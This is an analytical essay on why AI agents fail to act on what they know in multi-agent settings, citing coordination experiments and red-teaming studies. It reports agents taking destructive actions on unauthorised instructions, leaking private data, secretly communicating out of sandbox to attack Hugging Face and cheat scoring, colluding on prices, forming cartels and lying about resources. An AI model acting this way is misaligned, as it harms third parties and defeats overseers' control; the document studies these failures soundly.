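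Anthropic instead concludes from its results that capability doesn't guarantee coordination. It notes that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and that a model that is better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner. Another of its experiments, in which groups of agents had to build a computer game together, supports this view. Agents on the oldest models kept making conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts, but only because their agents hardly worked on one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

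The two views are compatible if a model's ability to forecast is separate from what it uses the forecast for. Forecasting probably improves with capability. How a model uses its forecasts also depends on its goals and training, and Anthropic changes both between models, so Mythos 5's record can't be attributed to capability alone. Payne's tournament is the clearest example of this separation. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate forecasts in open-ended games, but across the tournament it also went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike in 64 percent of its games, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.2 and 29 percent for Gemini. The tournament included only three models and the game rewarded escalation, so the result doesn't establish a general rule.

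A better test would interrupt the migration runs at intervals and ask each agent what the others would do next. Researchers could then check whether the agents with the most accurate forecasts were also the first to stop. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests only that stronger models will probably end a conflict sooner. Every model in the experiment still started one, and a stronger model can do more damage before it stops.

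## Why models do not always act on what they know

The agents in the migration experiment assumed sabotage, though they could probably have explained, if asked, that colleagues sometimes get conflicting instructions. At the end of its post on that and other experiments, Anthropic wrote that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives and that consensus isn't necessarily evidence. In its view, the models lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting."

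A disposition is a tendency to do something when the occasion arises. Someone who can list the signs of a phone scam but never thinks of them when the phone rings has the knowledge but not the disposition to use it. If models are like this, teaching them more facts about loops would help little, but training or instructing them to use those facts could help a lot.

Anthropic does not report testing whether the models have the abstract knowledge, although models this capable very probably do. The main evidence for the claim is two experiments on how agents handle information from other agents.

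### A lying scout and scattered facts

In one experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which route to take. It relies on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decisions. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out because a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

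Suppose traffic on the inland road is moving at 50 km/h. For the coast road, two honest scouts report 40 and 42, and the liar reports 90. A listener that averages all three reports gets 57 and wrongly takes the coast road, while one that ignores the liar gets 41 and goes inland. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies, one that averaged every report and one that dropped the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

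As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

Only some possible causes of a low score fit Anthropic's explanation. A listener may identify the liar and keep using its reports, which would be a clear failure to act on what it knows. Another may never compare the reports, or may lose track of which scout said what. The score counts only correct decisions, so all these listeners would look equally gullible.

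The other experiment gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. For example, all four might know the same three good things about candidate A, while each knows one good thing about candidate B that the others don't. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, although the group has three for A and four for B. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

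Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

That last figure makes this the stronger experiment, because it shows that the models could weigh the evidence once it was all in one place. The groups therefore went wrong in sharing the evidence or in using it. Anthropic points to research on human groups, in which people either never mention what only they know, or mention it but don't insist once the others agree with each other. We can't tell from the share of correct votes which of these happened. An agent that doesn't share a decisive fact may not realise that the others lack it, which has little to do with whether it knows that consensus isn't proof.

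Mythos 5 also did fairly well in both experiments without any prompting, so the missing disposition isn't a fixed feature of language models.

Shapira and colleagues saw a similar failure in their two Claude agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher emailed both agents, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents suspected a trick. When the researcher offered other proof of identity, Doug objected that accepting it would let the sender define what counted as proof.

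Doug's objection was sound, but neither agent applied it to its own check. They asked the supposedly stolen Discord account whether it was genuine, and they believed the answer. One of them then called their agreement "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same account. They were right that the email was a trick, but a real impostor would have given them the same reassurance.

### The agent that disabled its own email

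On February 2, 2026, Natalie Shapira asked Ash, her colleague Chris Wendler's AI agent, to keep an invented password secret. Ash agreed, but then announced in a Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret. Shapira asked it to delete the email, but its email program had no command for that.

Ash told Shapira that it could reset the whole account, ignore the email from then on, or try again to delete it through a browser. She could also delete the copy in her own sent folder, which was the option Ash recommended. It warned that a reset "would delete ALL emails, not just one", but Shapira told it to reset. Ash kept looking for alternatives, then presented the reset again as the "nuclear" solution. Shapira approved it and confirmed when Ash asked.

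The reset wiped Ash's local email setup, which had taken a long time to install, and Wendler had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone. Wendler checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

In the February paper, Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agent, Ash, "lacked common sense" and compared its behaviour to the frame problem. They argued that Ash followed instructions without understanding how its actions would affect the wider system, and didn't realise that its owner would also lose the use of the email.

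Ash's warning counts against this reading. Ash described the reset as drastic, suggested something milder and asked for confirmation, so unlike Dennett's robot R1, it had at least connected the action with a serious side effect.

However, Ash predicted the wrong side effect. It expected to lose all the emails and keep a working account, but the emails stayed on the provider's server and Ash lost access to them. Many people who have reinstalled an email program would have known that reinstalling one doesn't empty the mailbox. So Ash lacked some relevant knowledge, and its warning makes it look better informed than it was.

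Ash also asked the wrong person for confirmation. Shapira had no authority over the account and lost nothing when Ash reset it, so her confirmation did not protect Wendler. The instructions came from Shapira, although the paper describes Ash as following its owner's instructions. A competent human assistant with the same imperfect understanding of email would have called Wendler before resetting the account.

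Elsewhere in the paper, Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation that fits better. They write that agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and whom their actions affect, and tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. Ash knew in general that the reset was extreme, but it was wrong about what the reset would do and left the decision to someone who had no right to make it.

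A later web version by Shapira and colleagues keeps the diagnosis of missing common sense and the comparison with the frame problem. It changes "mail server" to "mail application", which is more accurate because the server was unharmed. On the project's home page, they put it differently: "The values were right; the judgment was catastrophic." The logs fit poor judgement better than simple ignorance, but the phrase doesn't explain why the judgement was poor.

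An agent can recognise that an action is drastic and still not pause. A screenshot on Simon Willison's blog shows another agent, apparently also running on OpenClaw, deleting a user's emails in bulk. It labelled one command a "Nuclear option", didn't ask for confirmation, and wrote a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. The user told it to stop three times over three minutes, and it carried on. The screenshot doesn't show whether these messages had reached the model by then, so the agent may not have been ignoring them.

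### Four explanations

An agent may fail to use its knowledge because it did not retrieve that knowledge, because it gave its task more weight, because its training rewarded compliance too strongly, or because the knowledge is too shallow to use. The missing disposition that Anthropic describes could be any of the first three.

These explanations predict different results for a simple test in which the owner of one of the two polite email assistants adds the line "The sender may be another automatic assistant" to its instructions.

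| Explanation | Why the assistant keeps replying | Predicted effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge not retrieved | Nothing in a polite message brings mail loops to mind | Ends most loops |
| Task outweighs knowledge | It considers the loop but gives priority to answering every message | Changes little, because the instruction to answer still stands |
| Training rewards compliance | It has learned to satisfy whoever is writing | Helps at first, but fails when the other side asks for an answer |
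| Knowledge is shallow | It can describe a mail loop but can't work out that it is in one | Makes it mention loops while it goes on replying |

Other wordings would help to separate the explanations. If the warning fails but "You may leave messages unanswered" works, the assistant was probably putting its task ahead of what it knew. If both fail but "Stop after five messages in one thread" works, the assistant could follow a rule but couldn't apply the general idea. That rule would end the loop, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had recognised the problem, because the person who wrote the rule had already identified it.

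More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. Ash diagnosed Flux's loop but didn't step in, so retrieval wasn't the problem there. It may have been the problem when Ash started two endless programs.

### Knowledge that stays unused

The best evidence for a retrieval failure comes from Shapira and colleagues, who gave an agent called Jarvis access to an owner's mailbox in which they had planted private details. Jarvis refused when someone asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email. When asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number, along with a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis evidently had some rule or knowledge about protecting Social Security numbers, but the second request didn't mention one.

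In the experiment by Saxena and colleagues, reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the character's mental state more than doubled its score for predicting behaviour. This is one of the closest available results to a test of a one-line warning. It suggests that a reminder can help a model use a good deal of the knowledge it would otherwise leave unused, although this model was small and still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

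An agent may also fail to store a lesson it has just stated. After Doug warned Mira about a researcher's suspicious requests, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised not to comply with them. Shapira and colleagues later searched Mira's memory files and couldn't find a lasting record of the new policy. If none exists, Mira could agree to the same request in its next session, even though it would probably give the right answer if asked about the danger.

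### When the task wins

A failure to retrieve knowledge can't fully explain why an agent takes a risk it has just stated. In the migration experiment, the Mythos Preview agent that considered locking out the others had already noted that they might be real colleagues, so reminding it of this would have given it no new information.

Sometimes an agent has little reason to act on what it knows. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Any of the agents could probably have explained how such congestion arises. But an agent that cut its own requests would have barely reduced the congestion and might have lost its place to the others.

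This loop is like the prisoner's dilemma, so warning one agent would achieve little. A shared rule could work. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on one, but adds that this depends on the agents' instructions and on the underlying model's tendency to cooperate.

### Training to comply

Anthropic points out that most applications test models on following instructions, where the only objective is to fulfil a user's request. As a result, models get little experience with people or agents who might exploit them.

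Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which eagerness to help produced an escalating loop. The agent Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove his name. He rejected that as inadequate and rejected each later offer too, and each rejection led to a larger concession. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed, offered to delete the whole memory file, took that offer back, and finally agreed to leave the server.

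The researchers suspect that Ash's training, which rewarded being helpful and responding to distress, made this possible. The ending fits that explanation. Over more than an hour, Ash had repeatedly promised to leave, but it agreed to stay as soon as Wendler told it that this was its server.

But agents don't comply with everything. Ash rejected more than 14 attempts to give it hidden or disguised commands. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite flattery and assurances that nobody would be harmed. Those requests resembled well-known attacks, which developers train models to refuse. A thank-you from another assistant doesn't resemble any attack, so this training would probably not help with a mail loop.

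In the case of the six researchers, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute incoming messages, and Shapira and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without one. The email assistants could have the same problem if the surrounding program sends whatever the model writes, because even "No reply is needed" would go out as a reply.

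*PaperGuide* (2026) offers a little evidence that training can narrow the gap. In that paper, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained to read scientific papers efficiently, had to calculate a score for each of three options and then choose one. When it had correctly identified the best option, it chose that option 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size.

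These percentages cover only the steps in which the models identified the best option, which were 16.5 and 13.7 percent of the total. Both models failed mainly because they got the calculation wrong. The trained model chose another option about half the time even when its reasoning contained the right answer.

### Shallow knowledge

The task in *PaperGuide* comes from research on *bandit problems*. A player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts, and has to balance using the best machine so far against trying the others. A standard method, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each machine this score:

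score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. Suppose that after 100 plays, one machine has paid 0.6 on average over 90 plays and another has paid 0.5 on average over 10. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.46, so the player should try the second machine again, because the player knows much less about that machine.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B had to write out a method for scoring machines, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right machine in 89 percent of its calculations but didn't reliably choose that machine. Models tended to be greedy, which in this test means choosing the best-scoring machine among those already tried.

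This is hard to explain as a failure of retrieval, because the model had just written the answer, and a one-line reminder to use the method would have added almost nothing. But Gemma2 27B is an old model, and a slot machine that pays nothing is a much weaker signal than a user's request, so the result doesn't show how a strong current agent would behave in a conversation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same problem in board games. A model can write a correct algorithm for a game but fail to carry it out because it loses track of the position. It may then suggest a move that would be right in games from its training data but is wrong in the current position. Telling the model to track each value carefully helps somewhat, but the book calls this cumbersome and error-prone. Running the algorithm in an ordinary program avoids the problem. In a mail loop, a program would count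 the messages, since a model that can explain why the count matters may still miscount.

A model may also know every relevant fact and fail to combine them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites earlier research in which models often answered each part of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. This gap didn't shrink in larger models, because their accuracy improved faster on single steps than on combinations. An email assistant could likewise answer correctly that the sender is a machine, that it has already thanked the machine, and that the machine answers every message, and still send another thank-you.

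*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* also gives the strongest reason to doubt a single explanation. On a full benchmark, failing to act on what they knew was the largest source of error for all the strong systems, including a reasoning model. Depending on the system and the situation, this happened because the system failed to combine facts, was distracted by irrelevant cues, or chose the next step poorly.

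One of the systems, JEV, selects from a list of options without writing any text. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, JEV read its situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, more than extra facts ever did. If loops work the same way, telling a model "The sender may be an automatic assistant" would help less than telling it "Bring this thread to an end". However, JEV can't reason in writing before it chooses, and a model with that ability may need less help working out the goal from the fact.

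### Measuring the gap fairly

The best evidence for the gap from outside the companies that develop the models comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team of mostly university researchers. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, they had agents navigate simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated an agent's beliefs about its surroundings both by asking it and by reading its internal activity, and used its behaviour to estimate how it valued each possible action.

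The agents' beliefs and values were often more accurate than their behaviour. This agrees with what Sobotka and colleagues found in repeated games, and supports the part of Anthropic's claim that separates knowing from acting. But Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure, so the results don't show that a missing disposition caused the failures.

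Researchers also need a fair standard for what an agent should have known. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes one for agents that manage stock over a long period while demand changes without notice. It compares each agent with two fixed policies. One ignores every sign that demand has changed and scores 0, and the other draws the best possible conclusions from the information the agent has and scores 1.

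Suppose these policies earn $100 and $160, and an agent earns $130. Its score is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. A policy with access to the true demand might earn $200, which is $70 more than the agent. Earning $40 of that difference would require information the agent didn't have, so only the other $30 reflects its own mistakes. *STOCKTAKE* then uses the agent's written reasoning to measure how long the agent took to detect the change and whether its actions matched its conclusions.

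A test of loops could use the same standard. When the question about the sofa went around six firms, five of the agents had no sign of a loop on the first lap, so a fair test wouldn't count their messages on that lap as failures. It would count only messages sent after a careful reader of the same messages would have suspected a loop.

None of these studies compared agents in a loop that got a one-line warning with agents that didn't. Researchers could easily adapt Anthropic's experiment with the scouts by telling some listeners that a scout might lie, and giving others a rule for dropping a scout that two others contradict. If the warning alone brought the Sonnet models close to Mythos 5, that would be good evidence that they had the knowledge and weren't using it. If only the rule worked, it would be more likely that their knowledge was shallow.

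The same warning would have to go to the groups with scattered facts, where success depends on believing one agent against the other three. Anthropic argues that a general increase in scepticism would fix one of these problems and make the other worse. Similarly, an email assistant that suspects a machine behind every short, polite message will end the mail loop but leave some customers without an answer.

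## Whether knowledge carries over to unfamiliar settings

An email assistant that could tell an auto-responder from a customer wouldn't have to either answer every message or suspect every sender. People learn the difference by dealing with both. A language model has to learn it in training, so it matters what the training contains.

### What training covers

A model first learns from text, which describes human dealings in great detail but contains much less about AI agents dealing with each other, because until recently there were hardly any such agents. Developers then train the model further, mostly by rewarding it for doing what a user asks.

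Some developers have recently added practice with other agents to their models' training. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to start *subagents*, helpers that each take on part of a task, and to exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that this is the only kind of multi-agent training publicly known so far. He expects more varied kinds to follow.

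A current model has therefore read about equals in almost every situation, and may have practised giving and taking orders. It has had much less practice dealing with an unknown agent as an equal, which is the position of the two polite email assistants. Anthropic sees the same divide in how agents perform, in that they work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting a result back, but have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

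### Assumptions that hold for people

Much of what people know about getting along depends on facts about people that nobody needs to state. "Let it blow over" is good advice in a quarrel between neighbours because both will get tired of it. An AI agent keeps working until it finishes, gets stuck or runs out of budget, so a conflict between agents may continue for a long time if one waits for the other to lose interest.

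A model may understand very well how reputation helps keep traders honest, but that knowledge is of little use in a market where nobody keeps a record of past dealings. A café that short-changes a regular customer loses her business and probably that of her friends. An agent that starts each session with a few notes may not know that it has dealt with a particular seller before, and the seller's owner can replace its agent with a fresh copy under a new name. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to protect when they start trading, and that they can't turn to a court or count on colleagues to remember them.

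People also rely on others being different from themselves. When an accident blocks a main road, some drivers take the bypass, some wait, and some go home. Nobody plans this, but it keeps the bypass from getting all the traffic.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may not have that protection. In an early version of an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a game together, 30 agents came online at the same time. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile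 itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, the surrounding program and their context, so when all three are alike, the agents act alike, even with a huge range of options. The company expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different contexts and come from different companies.

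Agents that all make the same choice about a limited resource can start a dangerous loop, whereas choosing the same name is only a small nuisance. The agents that flooded a shared job queue all responded to congestion by sending requests more often, which made it worse. In one run, only about one request in 20,500 succeeded.

Similar agents can also coordinate at the expense of others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale. If everyone charges 15, a seller that drops its price to 14.99 should take all the sales, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

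Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The second is less clearly collusion, because competition can also bring prices together, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. But a seller that expects its copies to match every price cut has little reason to lower its price, so similar agents may be able to keep prices high without an agreement.

Copies can divide up work when they have a reason to. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. One likely reason is that a separate agent accepted only new findings, so agents gained nothing by repeating each other's work.

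### "What if everyone does this?"

When a child drops litter, parents ask, "What if everyone did that?" The child can fairly answer that not everyone will, since one person's litter doesn't make strangers drop theirs. The parent is asking about fairness, not predicting what others will do. For copies of one model, the question is also a prediction, because whatever one copy does, the others will probably do too.

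Suppose an online service fails, and a thousand copies of one agent each decide to try again in exactly a minute. Their requests all arrive in the same second, and the service fails again. Every agent then makes the same decision, so the agents form a dangerous loop without exchanging any messages.

An agent that asked what would happen if every agent did this could instead wait a random time of up to 100 seconds. If all thousand agents followed that rule, the service would receive about ten requests a second. The random waits would spread out the requests even if the agents were copies that otherwise behaved alike.

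An agent can use its own first idea as a rough forecast of what its copies will do. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total reward. An agent that expected its copies to share its plan would have seen that defecting wouldn't give it an advantage. But the forecast can be wrong. In the game-building experiment, 12 of the 30 agents didn't choose the common branch name, and an agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with a copy.

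### Following the majority

Agents that start with different opinions can also come to agree by copying one another. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice, and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree with the others.

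For nearly all the models, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose the first option:

P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

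In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the majority and has a 50 percent chance of joining it. If β is 1, the chance is about 60 percent, so the majority stays roughly the same size. If β is 2, the chance is 69 percent and the majority tends to grow. For small majorities, β therefore works like the gain of the book-price loop, with 1 as the threshold for growth.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, because individual agents keep making random choices. De Marzo and colleagues estimate the threshold at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, the majority force also weakened once groups became large enough. They estimated that the largest groups that could reliably agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still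 well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

More capable models generally followed the majority more strongly. But all the models are old, and the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once. Following the majority was also reasonable, because nothing else distinguished the options. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the test had no correct answer, so it couldn't show whether agents would resist a majority that was wrong.

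*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) addresses that question with claims that can be false, using simulated groups of up to 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models tested, the groups confidently adopted false claims. An agent in such a group would see thousands of others agree, although they might mostly be copying one another.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's game-building experiment tested whether newer models coordinate better on shared work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The agents proposed code changes, which took effect only after someone merged them.

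Anthropic measured the share of changes that agents merged and how much they worked on the same code. For the second measure, it looked at how much of each agent's files other agents wrote, and gave more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 80 percent of one file and 20 percent of another, its score would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that worked only on its own files would score 0.

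Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged only a small share of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping to separate files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, managed to share files as well, though sharing was low for every model.

Newer models therefore did better, but mostly by avoiding one another. This is a sensible way to prevent loops, since agents that never touch the same file can't undo each other's changes to it. It doesn't help when the work can't be divided, as when two assistants write in the same email thread.

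Instructions based on human organisations made little difference. Some groups had to form teams for jobs such as programming, artistic direction and testing, and others had a chief executive who assigned the work, but the games were bad in every version. The results come from one kind of project and, like those of the migration experiment, can't show whether capability or training made the difference.

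### The case for training agents together

If models lack practice with equals, developers could provide it. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expects them to do so because groups of agents can be faster and more accurate than a single agent. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a research system with several agents did 90.2 percent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent, although such systems use 3.75 times as much text as a single agent. The system's engineers had written instructions that specified the agents' roles and how many agents to start.

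Epoch AI argues that training will replace such instructions, just as it removed the need to tell models to think step by step. Through trial and error, agents could learn how many helpers to start, how to divide a task, and how to avoid interfering with one another. Agents that got little done in training because they repeatedly jammed a queue might learn to hold back. Anthropic also calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, as evolution did on people.

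The risk is that agents learn a habit that was useful in training and apply it where it does harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate and offline. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

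OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to the way models generalised from multi-agent training, in which working with other agents through the official tool was useful. OpenAI found rare cases during training where agents without the tool improvised their own channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious forms of it rose sharply. The models carried the habit of collaborating into a new setting without the limits on when to collaborate.

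OpenAI also describes an agent that recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents was an important reason why agents deferred to one another. OpenAI itself writes more cautiously that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". The subagent explanation is plausible, because a subagent is usually right to obey the agent that started it, which passes on a user's request. But on the message board, the orders came from agents with no more authority than the recipients.

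Deference was probably only part of the cause. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, and its investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. Anderson adds that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade.

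OpenAI later tested similar tasks with the instructions and surrounding program that it uses in its products. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that the models could respect limits they had ignored during the incident. But the test changed both the instructions and the program, so it can't show how much a reminder alone would help.

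The agents applied a good deal of human knowledge on the message board. They appointed owners for shared files, set deadlines, and used "hold" and "veto" to coordinate. In one case, a file's owner stopped responding, so another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the missing file. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent.

In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. It copied the human practice of treating silence as consent, which can work when everyone has had time to read the proposal, but it had no good reason to think anyone had seen it.

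The agents also lacked reliable identities. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically, so that others could check that two messages came from the same sender. METR found at least 19 agents that posted the keys needed for such checks. But a signature doesn't show whether the sender has any authority, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

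OpenAI is now developing training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Such training can go too far. Anderson cites Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses, where Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

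### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers were testing how agents behave with strangers before language-model agents became common. In 2021, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds for such tests. In one world, players gather apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans the river. Agents learn to play in a world like this, then researchers put them among players they haven't met in training. An agent might do well with familiar partners who always clean the river, then fail with strangers who leave the job to others.

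Those agents learned only by trial and error and had no general knowledge from text. Melting Pot could therefore test whether learned behaviour carried over to new partners, but not whether an agent could use knowledge about people or institutions. Concordia, a later DeepMind framework, applied the idea to language models. A 2024 contest used it to test agents with unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling over a price or agreeing on which pub to visit.

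Companies use few such tests to assess new models. When Anderson wrote in August 2026, Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in the reports that developers publish with their models, apart from some basic ones in Anthropic's report on Opus 5. Vending Bench Arena tests how models deal with rivals, but a model that competes well there may still get stuck in a loop of sending thank-you messages to an auto-responder.

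A more direct test would put an email assistant in the same thread with each of three partners: a copy of itself, another company's model, and a simple auto-responder. The assistant and its copy might both stop after a short "Thanks, all done", because they have learned to treat it as the end of a conversation. The auto-responder would answer that message like any other. If the assistant stopped with its copy but kept replying to the auto-responder, it would have learned a convention that works with familiar partners, but not how to recognise the loop.

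## What tests of multi-agent systems can and cannot show

The test with three partners would measure how one assistant handles one kind of loop, but not how often such loops happen at work or how fifty assistants would affect one another over a month. Researchers study multi-agent systems in four main ways, which support different conclusions.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
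|---|---|---|---|
| Open red-teaming | Let people try to make agents fail | A failure is possible | How often it happens |
| Controlled experiment | Repeat one situation many times and change one thing | How often a failure happens there, and why | Whether other situations are similar |
| Long simulation | Run a group for days or weeks in an artificial world | Behaviour can drift, and small problems can build up | How likely each outcome is |
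| Observation of live systems | Study agents doing real work | A failure happens in practice and has a cost | What caused it, and how many cases nobody noticed |

A single red-teaming success is enough to show that a failure is possible. Ash's two programs, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that a careful agent would never leave an endless program running. Shapira and colleagues list ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour, which twenty researchers found in two weeks. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose what to try and which results to write up. A larger team might have found many more vulnerabilities in the same agents.

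A controlled experiment can measure how often something happens because researchers repeat the same situation and count every run. It can also identify a cause if they change one thing and keep the rest the same. For example, Shimao and colleagues showed agents the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, and the committees drifted apart more slowly. A comparison between two models is weaker evidence about causes, because models differ in size, training and much else.

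Most experiments last minutes or hours, so they miss problems that take days to develop. A wrong entry in an agent's notes may do no harm until other agents have copied it and the original message is no longer in any agent's context. Long simulations can catch such problems, but they are expensive to repeat.

Live systems have real owners and real consequences, but researchers rarely control the conditions and often don't know how many interactions went well. Because Wikipedia publishes every edit, Geiger and Halfaker could show that few reverts between bots were conflicts. The records of a mail loop between two companies, however, are in two private mailboxes. The cases that become public also tend to be dramatic, since harmless loops, such as an exchange of forty thank-yous, are unlikely to be reported. Anderson's three examples from the past year are the Hugging Face attack, an espionage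 campaign, and an attempt to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation built by their company, Emergence AI. Groups of ten agents spent 15 days in a town with more than 40 places, New York's weather and live news. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, three kinds of memory and more than 120 tools, and it died if it ran out of energy. The town's rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and the agents could pass new ones with 70 percent of the vote.

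Five towns started identical except for the models their agents ran on. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. In the table below, the crime totals for the first four towns come from Donmez (2026), *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

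| Town | Agents alive at the end | Assaults, thefts and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The models' ranking depends on which measure is used. By crimes alone, GPT-5-mini looks almost as safe as Claude, but its agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, and all ten died within a week. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In a typical lie, an agent told the others it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed it still had some.

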